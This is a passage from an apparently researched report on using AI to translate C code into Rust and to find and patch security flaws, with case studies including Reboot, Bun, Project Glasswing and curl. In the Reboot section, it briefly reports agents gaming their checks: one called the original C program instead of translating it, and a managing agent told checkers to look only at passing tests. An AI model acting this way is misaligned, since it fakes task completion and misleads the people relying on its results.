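Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only move its data, so a customer who has committed to three years of cloud spending might have to pay two suppliers at once. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Commission has also proposed exempting many custom-made services under contracts signed before 12 September 2025, though the ban on switching charges would still apply to them. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that the EU's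 Council and Parliament still disagreed about the proposed changes in June 2026.

These rules help customers who want to leave, but not those whose provider withdraws a model at 60 days' notice. A minimum notice period would give them time to compare guarantees before choosing a replacement. Kim argues that longer notice would cost providers little, since so few customers leave when a model is retired.

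## Translating C into Rust automatically

Nobody forces the owner of an old C program to change it, whereas AI providers make their customers change models every year or so. If replacing the program costs too much, the owner may still be able to translate it. Engineers or AI agents rewrite each part in Rust and try to preserve its behavior. The result is memory-safe as long as any passages marked "unsafe" are correct. Memory safety is a weaker guarantee than a proof of correctness, but nobody has to write a specification, because the old program serves as one. The hard part is showing that the new program behaves like the old one.

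### From C to safe Rust, step by step

Computers send website names across the internet in pieces, each preceded by a byte that gives its length. For example.com, the message begins with the number 7, followed by the letters of "example". The C function below copies one such piece from a network message, `src`, into the program's memory, `dst`. It simplifies a function that Sartakov (2026) translated in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*.

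```c
int read_label(char *src, char *dst) {
    int len = src[0];
    memcpy(dst, src + 1, len);
    return len;
}
```

Both `src` and `dst` are pointers, which in C are bare memory addresses. Neither records how much memory the function may use. If an attacker sends 60 letters and `dst` has room for 20, the function overwrites the 40 bytes after it, which may hold something important.

Engineers first split the program into parts small enough to translate and check. Sartakov starts with functions that call no other function in the program, then moves to functions that call only those already translated.

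The next step is the translation itself. A rule-based tool called c2rust converts C mechanically, with roughly this result:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn read_label(
    src: *mut c_char, dst: *mut c_char) -> c_int {
    let len = *src as c_int;
    memcpy(dst as *mut c_void,
           src.offset(1) as *const c_void, len as size_t);
    return len;
}
```

This Rust code still works like C. Its pointers have no lengths, the word "unsafe" switches off the compiler's protection, and the attack works as before. But the program should still do what it did, so engineers have a working Rust version to improve. Alternatively, they can skip this version and ask a language model to translate the C directly into ordinary Rust.

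The engineers then compile the new code and run the old and new versions on the same inputs. If the compiler reports an error or the outputs differ, the model gets the details and tries again.

Finally, they remove the unsafe parts:

```rust
pub fn read_label(src: &[u8], dst: &mut [u8]) -> usize {
    let len = src[0] as usize;
    dst[..len].copy_from_slice(&src[1..1 + len]);
    len
}
```

Here `src` and `dst` are slices, which combine an address with a length. Rust checks the length before copying, so a 60-letter piece stops the program with an error instead of overwriting its memory. But every function that calls `read_label` must now supply slices too, so the change spreads through the program, and the engineers have to compile and test again.

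Variables shared by the whole program are harder to make safe, because Rust requires protection against two parts of the program changing them at once. Sartakov had to convert 37 of them. When he put locks on three at the same time, the program compiled and connected to the network but transferred no data, because parts of it were stuck waiting for each other. He found the fault only by running real traffic through the program.

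### Why equivalence is hard to show

Let *old*(*x*) and *new*(*x*) be what the two programs do with input *x*. C leaves some operations undefined, such as writing past the end of an array, and a program that performs one may crash, corrupt its data or appear to work. Let *D* be the set of inputs that never trigger undefined behaviour. The translation is behaviourally equivalent if

*new*(*x*) = *old*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

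This definition can leave out what the owner cares about. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a typed password into an eight-byte array and compares it with the correct one. A long enough input overwrites the variable that records whether the password matched, so an attacker can get in without knowing the password. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without this flaw.

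But the correct password has eight characters, and C adds a ninth byte to mark the end of a string, so even the correct password overflows the array. *D* therefore contains only wrong passwords, and a translation that rejected everyone would be equivalent under the definition. Gemini's version is better because it does what the programmer evidently meant, although that intent can't be determined from the C code alone.

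C lets two pointers refer to the same piece of memory, and old programs often use this to let several functions update one record. Safe Rust normally forbids this sharing if either pointer can change the data. The translator must then work out which part of the program should own the record and reorganise the code, so the Rust no longer matches the C line by line.

Old programs also often lack good tests. According to *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), many translation tools check only the whole program's output or rely on handwritten tests. Testing each function separately makes errors easier to locate, but the two languages store the same data differently, so a test cannot pass a value directly from one to the other.

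Zhang and colleagues translate the language Go into Rust. They have a model write converters to and from a common format. If *f* converts a Go value to Rust and *g* converts it back, they first check that *g*(*f*(*v*)) = *v* for sample values. Then they run the Go and Rust versions of a function on the same inputs and compare the results. On six projects, their success rate averaged 95.8%, both for compiling and for matching outputs.

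A proof of equivalence would cover every input in *D*, not only the ones the engineers tried. For `read_label`, a prover would assume that both areas of memory are large enough and show that the two versions copy the same bytes for any message. Equivalence is much harder to prove for large programs, because the proof must relate all of their data structures and the ways they use files and networks. A translation proved equivalent would also keep the old program's mistakes.

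Safe Rust does not remove logic errors either. If a model wrote `src[0..len]` instead of `src[1..1 + len]` in the last version of the function, the program would copy the length byte and lose the final letter. The compiler would accept this code, and no memory error would occur. A Rust program can also stop when it reaches a case its programmer thought impossible. Wallach says this caused an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

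### How well translation worked in 2026

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measurements. Its system, Reboot, translated six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Interpreters are attractive targets for attackers because they often run code from strangers.

Reboot's agents first strip features from the C program one or a few at a time. They reduced a JavaScript interpreter, mujs, in 16 stages until it could do little more than print fixed text. They translated that version into Rust, then restored the features in Rust and tested the program after each stage. A person had to intervene 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time.

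None of the six translations contained unsafe code, and all six passed every test the agents had. Wang and colleagues had also written tests that the agents never saw.

| Program | Language it runs | Lines of C | Lines of Rust | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | Wren | 8,325 | 12,191 | 92% |
| awk | AWK | 6,332 | 9,514 | 79% |
| gnu-bc | bc | 7,525 | 6,784 | 79% |
| mujs | JavaScript | 17,090 | 16,235 | 75% |
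| picoc | C | 8,486 | 14,259 | 70% |
| pocketpy | Python | 23,271 | 24,348 | 62% |

A perfect score on the available tests is therefore weak evidence that a translation is equivalent to the original. Wang and colleagues also translated mujs without the feature-by-feature method. Both versions passed all 187 of the agents' tests, so an owner with only those tests could not have told them apart. But the feature-by-feature version passed 84% of the official JavaScript tests that the C original passes, and the other version passed 36%. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Reboot used.

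Agents sometimes cheated. In one trial without the feature-by-feature method, the translating agent called the original C program instead of translating it. In a second attempt, the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. Owners should therefore keep some tests that agents can't see or change.

The security results were better. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it and attacked the result. The translation eliminated 14 of them and turned 4 more into crashes or similar failures. The other 2 still let an attacker crash the program by making it call itself too many times, which Rust does not prevent. The model may have known the published fixes for some of these flaws, so some of the improvement may not come from the translation itself.

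Sartakov's method needed more human work and left more unsafe code. He translated iodine, a network tool with about 12,500 lines of C, in 37 hours over four working days. After each change, he sent real traffic through the program for at least 30 seconds. The mechanical translation contained 463 uses of pointer arithmetic and other risky memory operations, and 198 remained at the end, mostly in code that interacts with the operating system. He got his best results with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, which suggests that frequent testing can make up for a weaker model.

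Translation can also make programs slower. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared C programs with their c2rust translations. Of 19 operations, 12 ran more than 3% slower in Rust, and the worst ran 62.2% slower. One cause is that Rust checks array positions even when they cannot be out of range. A loop in the compression program bzip2 uses positions from 0 to 255 in an array of 256 items, but the compiler does not detect this, so the program checks the position every time.

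Much of the lost speed can be recovered. Yuan and colleagues gave a model rules for fixing nine common causes of slowdown and tried it on 12 other programs. It sped up 40 of 41 operations, and 18 became faster than the original C. Reboot's translations, which nobody had tuned for speed, took between 1.16 and 2.62 times as long as the C programs to run their test suites. That slowdown may not matter for a program that mostly waits for a network, but it could for one that must respond within a fixed time.

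DARPA's *TRACTOR* programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Wallach, who manages it, had the idea in December 2022, and six teams started work in June 2025. Some rely mainly on machine learning and others on analysing the code. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. The first tests used small C programs written for the purpose, and Wallach thought it was too early to say which team was ahead.

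AI models have since improved so quickly that Wallach himself asks whether the programme is still necessary. He answers that translating code is easier than showing that the translation behaves like the original, and that a team will want that evidence before it abandons its old C code. Reboot's results on unseen tests support his view.

### The Bun rewrite

The largest AI translation with a detailed public record is that of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun was written mainly in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so the company had a commercial interest in the project's success.

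Sumner first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Other agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of data. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, up to 64 agents worked at once. Two more agents reviewed each change, seeing only the new code and assuming it was wrong.

Bun also had an unusually good test suite, with more than 60,000 tests on Linux. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked for both versions. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three things a similar project would need: very thorough tests, a motivated engineer who knows the program well, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI without knowing how well it will work. Owners of neglected old software often lack the first two.

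The Rust version passed the whole test suite, but users and developers later found 19 mistakes that the translation had introduced, all of which the team has fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig program called a function inside an "assert", a check for programming errors, and the function ran every time. The Rust translation used a similar check that the compiler removes from released versions, so the function ran during development but not for users.

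About 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, most of which are single lines that use C or C++ components. Sumner expects that share to fall as the team tidies up the code. But Bun still depends on large C++ components that the agents did not translate, including its JavaScript engine.

The team merged the translation on 14 May and released it as a stable version on 20 August. The translation took 11 days and preparing the release took 14 weeks, though some of that time went into new features. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 2,475 open code changes from the project's bot on 27 July, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Shortly before the release, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained of repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 open changes.

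Early users had better results than one might expect from this backlog. Willison (2026) found in July that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already contained the Rust version, so that version was running on many computers before the stable release. The software company Prisma ran a preview in production and found it behaved better than the stable Zig version, but warned that people still needed to audit the unsafe code.

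The new version also fixed some long-standing faults. In one of Sumner's tests, a program that packaged the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 megabytes of memory with the old version and 609 with the new one. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports memory savings of 13% to 48% for web servers, but the same release also changed how Bun allocates memory, so Rust doesn't account for all of the savings.

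Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Bun's old problems came mainly from the quality of its programmers' code. Sumner agrees that other Zig projects did not have Bun's bugs, but he attributes them to Bun's unusual mixture of automatic and manual memory management. He adds that the team had tried to fix the memory leak in Zig but lacked the confidence to merge the change, because Zig does not clean up memory automatically as Rust does. Rust therefore seems to have helped, although a careful rewrite in Zig might have fixed some of the same bugs.

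### What a translated line costs

Published costs range from a few cents to $1,000 a line, largely because they include different things.

| Source | Cost per line | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate cited by Wallach | $1,000 | Rewriting old software, with no breakdown |
| The Great Refactor, a proposal | $1 | Staff, AI, grants, security testing and overheads for five years |
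| Bun | 31 cents | AI use before the merge, at list prices |
| Reboot | 6 to 13 cents on average | AI use only |

The figure for Bun is the reported $165,000 divided by the number of lines of Zig. It excludes staff time and all the work between the merge and the release, and Lockwood thinks it also excludes the cost of the test servers. The range for Reboot comes from the cheapest and most expensive translations, which cost $460 and $1,780. It excludes the researchers' time, including the 10 to 20 hours per program they spent on the unseen tests.

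Comparing Bun's 31 cents with the $1,000 estimate greatly exaggerates the saving from AI. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well could have translated it by hand in about a year. If each cost $280,000 with benefits and taxes, the translation would have cost $840,000, or about $1.60 a line. So the $1,000 estimate must either be for much harder programs or include much more than writing code, such as rediscovering what the program does, testing it and getting it approved. AI translation makes writing the code cheaper but may reduce those other costs much less.

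*The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposes spending $100 million to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030. Their itemised budget comes to about $98 million. They argue that companies such as Microsoft already use AI to translate some of their own code, while the volunteers who maintain many essential libraries cannot afford to.

| Item | Five-year cost |
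|---|---|
| Staff | $69.9 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million |
| Rent, insurance, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |

The AI budget of 5 cents a line looks small. It is slightly less than Reboot's average and a sixth of what Bun's translation cost per line. At Bun's rate, translating 100 million lines would cost $31 million for AI alone. The budget could still be enough, because models may become cheaper before 2030 and many libraries are simpler than Bun.

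Human checking is a tighter limit. The plan includes 15 Rust engineers to validate translations, so each would be responsible for about 6.7 million lines over five years, or roughly 5,800 every working day. Nobody can read that much code carefully, so the plan depends on automatic evidence that the Rust and C code are equivalent, which is the weakest part of the existing systems.

Even so, the project might be worth its price. Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of $2 billion by assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Each vulnerability would then cost $27,000 on average, so the estimate implies about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities in the translated code. Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 per million lines, and at that rate the translated code would contain 100,000. Old libraries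 that rarely change may contain far fewer. But the project would still cover its costs if the savings were only a twentieth of the estimate, as long as people installed the translated versions.

### Who will accept and maintain the new code

Open-source maintainers can refuse a translation, and users mostly install what the maintainers publish. A maintainer who has understood a C library for 20 years may not want to take responsibility for Rust that a model wrote in a weekend. Bun avoided this problem because its creator started the translation. Bradley and Sastry would hire five people to help with adoption, pay maintainers and involve them early. If a maintainer still refuses, a Linux distribution (an organisation that packages software for users) could ship the Rust version, but the distribution would then have to maintain it.

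Fewer programmers know Rust than C, and translation quality makes a large difference to those who do. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, c2rust turned pocketpy's 23,271 lines of C into 97,354 lines of Rust full of raw pointers, while Reboot produced 24,348 lines with no raw pointers. Prisma's engineers found Bun's Rust code easier to contribute to than the version they had been patching.

AI agents could do much of the maintenance, as they already do for Bun. In the month before Piirainen's complaint, Bun's bot made about 15,800 code changes and Sumner made 790. An owner who relies on agents this heavily needs good tests even more than one with a knowledgeable staff, because people can no longer check most changes themselves. The owner may also find it hard to stop using AI, even if the program no longer depends on a few C experts.

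These difficulties are smaller if engineers translate only the most exposed code. Google took this approach with Android's new code and some of Chrome's components. Wallach recommends starting with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside, because hand-written parsers in C and C++ are arguably the source of 80% of reported vulnerabilities. Translated parsers are also well suited to testing, since engineers can run the old and new versions on millions of files and compare the results.

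### Protecting C without translating it

An owner can sometimes get memory safety without changing languages. Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, adds memory checks to existing C and C++ programs. It attaches a hidden record to each pointer showing which memory the pointer may use, and stops the program if it tries to use that pointer to access any other memory. The piece of 60 letters would trigger this check in the original, unchanged `read_label`. The maintainers keep the code they know and have no translation to compare with the original.

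The drawbacks are slower programs, higher memory use and the need to recompile every library the program uses. Speed may not be a reason to prefer translation, though. Wang and colleagues note that Reboot's slowdown is comparable to those reported for tools that enforce memory safety in C. Recompiling is therefore likely to protect a program sooner than translation if its owner has the source code and can accept some slowdown.

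Rust's compiler finds many memory errors before the program runs, whereas Fil-C finds them only when they happen and then stops the program. A web server can restart within seconds, but a sudden stop may be dangerous in a medical device. A safe Rust program can also stop suddenly, as when `read_label` receives too long a name, but the compiler rules out some other errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Translation also helps with later verification, because engineers working on safe Rust can leave most questions about memory to the compiler and concentrate on proving what the program does.

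Some newer processors, including those in Apple's iPhone 17 and M5 Macs, offer another kind of protection. They can attach one of 16 tags to each block of memory and to the pointers that refer to it. If a program writes through a pointer whose tag doesn't match the block's, the processor stops it. If the tags are chosen at random, a stray pointer will match one time in 16, so this is weaker than checking the block's exact boundaries. An experimental design called CHERI records those boundaries in the pointers.

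Wallach objects to relying on hardware because it doesn't protect the old computers already in use. But owners often replace computers while keeping their programs, as the US agencies with 50-year-old systems and new hardware have done. If an old C program can run on a processor with tagged memory, its owner could get some protection with the next hardware purchase, often by changing only the software that allocates memory. The 23-year-old system that helps run US dams and power plants wouldn't get this protection until its owner replaced the hardware, which is as old as the software.

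## Finding and patching bugs with AI instead of rewriting

Translating a program into Rust removes most of its memory errors at once, but somebody has to test, accept and maintain what is effectively a new program. An owner can instead keep the old program and use AI to find and fix its flaws one at a time. A fix often changes only a few lines, needs no specification and reaches users as an ordinary update. By late 2026 AI had made flaws much easier to find, but people were struggling to check and fix everything it found.

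### How an automatic repair system works

Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that let a client ask for more bytes than it had sent, can illustrate the steps.

1. **Find.** The system fuzzes the program and has a language model read the code for likely mistakes. The model might notice that nothing compares the number the client sends with the length of its message.
2. **Reproduce.** The system writes an input that should trigger the suspected flaw and runs the program on it, with a tool that detects memory errors. If nothing goes wrong, the suspicion may be mistaken.
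3. **Patch.** A model works out the cause from the error report and the surrounding code, then writes a change.
4. **Check.** The system compiles the changed program, tries the triggering input again and runs the project's own tests. If any of these steps fails, the model gets the details and tries again.

A patch can pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose the model's patch makes the server reject any number above 100. The triggering input, "hello" with the number 500, no longer causes a leak, and the project's tests pass if they use only short messages. But a client that sends "hello" with the number 100 still receives 95 bytes it should not see. The correct patch compares the number with the message's actual length.

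### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and submitted 11 patches for them. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The counts of flaws found and patched combine all seven systems' results, so an owner who ran only one should expect fewer.

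Team Atlanta won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), which has several authors from Georgia Tech, a member of the winning team, attributes most of the gap to stability. Two rival systems fell behind after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space, probably because it crashed them. Another team earned the second-most points for finding flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its own submission software.

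Theori would have come second, but only 32% of its patch submissions were accurate, and the accuracy penalty put it third. Most teams checked a patch against several triggering inputs before submitting it. Three teams used a language model to judge at least some patches, and two fuzzed the patched program to check whether the flaw was gone.

DARPA added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their systems into critical software, and arranged for all seven systems to become open source. Later research suggests that planted flaws are easier to fix than accidental ones. *PatchIsland* (2026) tested a system that coordinates several AI agents. The system produced 27 correct patches for flaws that competition organisers had planted. Of its 14 patches for accidental flaws, 4 were correct and 10 were plausible but wrong. A planted flaw is usually in one place, while an accidental one may come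 from a misunderstanding that affects several parts of the program.

The number of files a patch changes can give reviewers some indication of its risk. Sajadi and colleagues found that AI-written patches that introduced vulnerabilities tended to change more files than other patches.

### Anthropic's queue of unpatched flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Within about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders cannot check that number, but Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws it finds in open-source projects.

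Each finding starts as an unchecked candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, who write and release a patch. Some reports go to maintainers without the outside check, often because the maintainers have asked for them early.

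The May figures below come from Anthropic's update, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
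| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

The share of candidates that Anthropic had reported rose from 6.9% to 13.4%, and the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6.1% to 12.4%. But Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every new patch, so the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

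The May and November figures are not fully comparable. The May candidates came from Mythos Preview, while the November total includes other Claude models, so the weekly increase overstates how fast any one model finds flaws. In November, Anthropic also stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates. Some of the backlog may never need a patch, because maintainers can decide that a bug poses no threat.

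In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were already overworked. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

The first reason no longer explains much. Every flaw reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, 61% of the flaws would still have had no known patch in November, though Anthropic may have since withdrawn some of them or marked them as duplicates.

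Human checking also causes delays before reports reach maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after this check. Some of the other findings were duplicates, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws it lacks the capacity to report. Another 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check, which leaves volunteers to find the false alarms.

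Companies fix flaws much faster in code they own than in code maintained by volunteers. Users of a new Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership, since a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer to receive and assess a report.

Shostack + Friends Blog draws a less favorable conclusion from the early totals. It argues that if people can trust language models to develop software, the models should be writing patches that work. The company figures weaken that argument because they suggest that the open-source totals mostly reflect how much time volunteers have, but they do not show how many of the 2,100 patches were correct.

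Delay is also risky because other people find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Attackers could also rediscover flaws that are waiting to be reported.

### Why another count shows only 217 fixes

Poireault's figure of 217 fixes comes from Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. For VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found both numbers accurate but noted that VulnCheck's gives a lower success rate.

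The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard. Between early September and 2 November, its count of fixes rose from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's rose from 421 to 629. This may be partly because Anthropic hides most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes. Garrity had also linked 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of the candidates.

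VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but the firms have reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and the percentage includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also exaggerates severity. Of the findings that both it and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

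Anthropic has responded to the shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers choose whether to receive reports. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its OSS Scanner, which offers free periodic scans to projects that sign up. GitHub and Microsoft have instead tried heavier filtering. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the two companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects in a pilot of Microsoft's scanning system, codenamed MDASH. When teams use the system on their own code, Microsoft sends validated findings to the GitHub alerts page that developers already use.

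### What happened at Firefox, curl and radare2

| Project | Who does the work | What AI found | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, a web browser | Over 100 developers | 271 flaws fixed in one version | Mozilla released all the fixes together in April |
| curl, a tool for transferring data | A small team of maintainers | 45 reported vulnerabilities | 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and 4 reports were mistaken |
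| radare2, a tool for analysing programs | One person, as a hobby | 372 reported vulnerabilities | The maintainer fixed about 200 in four days |

Firefox is the best case for AI patching. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed more than ten times as many flaws in version 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. The version 150 fixes came to fewer than three per developer over about two months.

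Mozilla has kept finding flaws in Firefox. Version 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The lower total does not prove that Firefox has few flaws left. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla now releases new versions more often and publishes a separate notice for each memory bug it finds internally, instead of grouping several together. The first change lowers the count per version, while the second raises it.

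The AI bug reports that curl received were mostly accurate but not very important. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, describes receiving 45 reports from Anthropic in one email on 5 November. His team agreed that 41 identified real problems but classed only 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. One report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it described. Some of Anthropic's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open 13 days later.

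The volume of reports has worn the curl team down. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) says that invented AI reports, once a serious nuisance, have almost disappeared since spring 2026. The accurate ones are harder to handle because nobody can responsibly ignore them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes key maintainers as overloaded, with no end to the reports in sight. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws.

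The maintainer of radare2, who writes as pancake, had a better experience with a much larger batch. He found no false alarms among Anthropic's 372 reports and used several AI tools to fix about 200 of the flaws in four days (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). But his employer had given him two weeks for the job, and he did much of the reviewing and testing by hand. Anthropic's suggested patches often dealt with the symptom instead of the cause, ignored how he had designed the program or missed similar bugs nearby. When he searched for those, the list grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a wider redesign.

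### How often an AI-written patch is right

The password-manager company 1Password has run the largest test of AI patches for difficult vulnerabilities, described in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The company's researchers chose six recent vulnerabilities, in programs including Linux and Chrome, that required changes in several places. They asked each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for 540 patches per vulnerability. Removing 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix left 6,080. The paper calls the bad patches FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

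| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else important | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes. They deliberately gave the models information of mixed quality, as a developer might. With carefully checked information about the flaw and the right way to fix it, 31% of patches were clean. With wrong information about the cause or the fix, only 15% were. A mistaken bug report can therefore make a model's patches worse, but most patches were not clean even when the information was accurate.

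More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were also fragile. They blocked the known route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in the program, where a different input might reach it. The Heartbleed patch that rejected numbers above 100 has a similar weakness.

These results don't apply to bugs in general. The six flaws were unusually hard, success varied greatly among them, and the models worked with default tool settings and limits on spending. Critics told 1Password that these limits may have held the models back. Anthropic replied that people can now generate patches faster than they can verify them, and that checks should run the patched program rather than rely on someone reading the code.

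An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If both models had the average success rate, a clean fix would cost about $8 to $11 in AI use. That excludes the work of telling each clean fix apart from about three other patches, many of which look just as good.

Newer models have overtaken both. The evidence on the newer models is encouraging but less systematic. pancake repaired radare2 with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, among others, but he chose and checked the fixes himself, so his speed doesn't show how often the models were right on their own. Anthropic's suggestions to him and to curl date from October and November, and many still needed rework. The FLAWED test would be easy to repeat with current models because 1Password has published its tools and all the patches.

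### Whether patching can win

Galois argues that defenders will lose an arms race between bug-finding models, because attackers need only one good bug while defenders have to find them all. The optimistic reply is that a program contains a limited amount of code and therefore a limited number of bugs. Defenders can win by patching if they remove bugs faster than programmers add new ones, and before attackers exploit them.

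The model used earlier for Android, in which the number of flaws settles at *nλ* (flaws added per year times their average lifetime in years), makes the first part of that condition precise. Patches complicate this because some add flaws of their own. If each fix adds *q* new flaws on average, the total settles at

*nλ*/(1 − *q*).

The program in the earlier example gained 100 flaws a year and settled at 250. If AI cuts a flaw's average lifetime from 2.5 years to six months, the total falls to 50. If AI-written code then adds flaws five times as fast, the total returns to 250. If half of all fixes also add another flaw, it doubles to 500. The formula no longer applies once *q* reaches 1, because fixes then add at least as many flaws as they remove.

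The race against attackers depends on relative speed. Let *A* be the average time that attackers would take to find a given flaw, and let *λ* now run until users have installed the fix. If both times follow exponential distributions, attackers get there first for a share of flaws equal to

*λ*/(*λ* + *A*).

If AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times faster, this share stays the same, so an arms race alone does not mean that defenders lose. Defenders lose ground if AI speeds up only part of their work. In the example below, the times for writing and installing fixes are close to the medians given earlier, and the other times are invented.

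| Average time in days | Before AI | AI speeds up finding only | AI speeds up every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Maintainers write a fix | 45 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Users install it | 87 | 87 | 8.7 |
| Total for defenders | 432 | 162 | 43.2 |
| Attackers find the flaw | 18,250 | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| Share that attackers find first | 2.3% | 8.2% | 2.3% |

When AI speeds up only the search for flaws, they last less than half as long as before, but attackers reach more than three times as many of them first. The middle column is closest to what open-source maintainers described in 2026.

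Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws, and warns that language models could shorten that time. Patches therefore protect people who update quickly but add some risk for those who don't. An owner who cannot install updates at all, like the operator of the 23-year-old system at American dams and power plants, may be worse off when others patch the same software.

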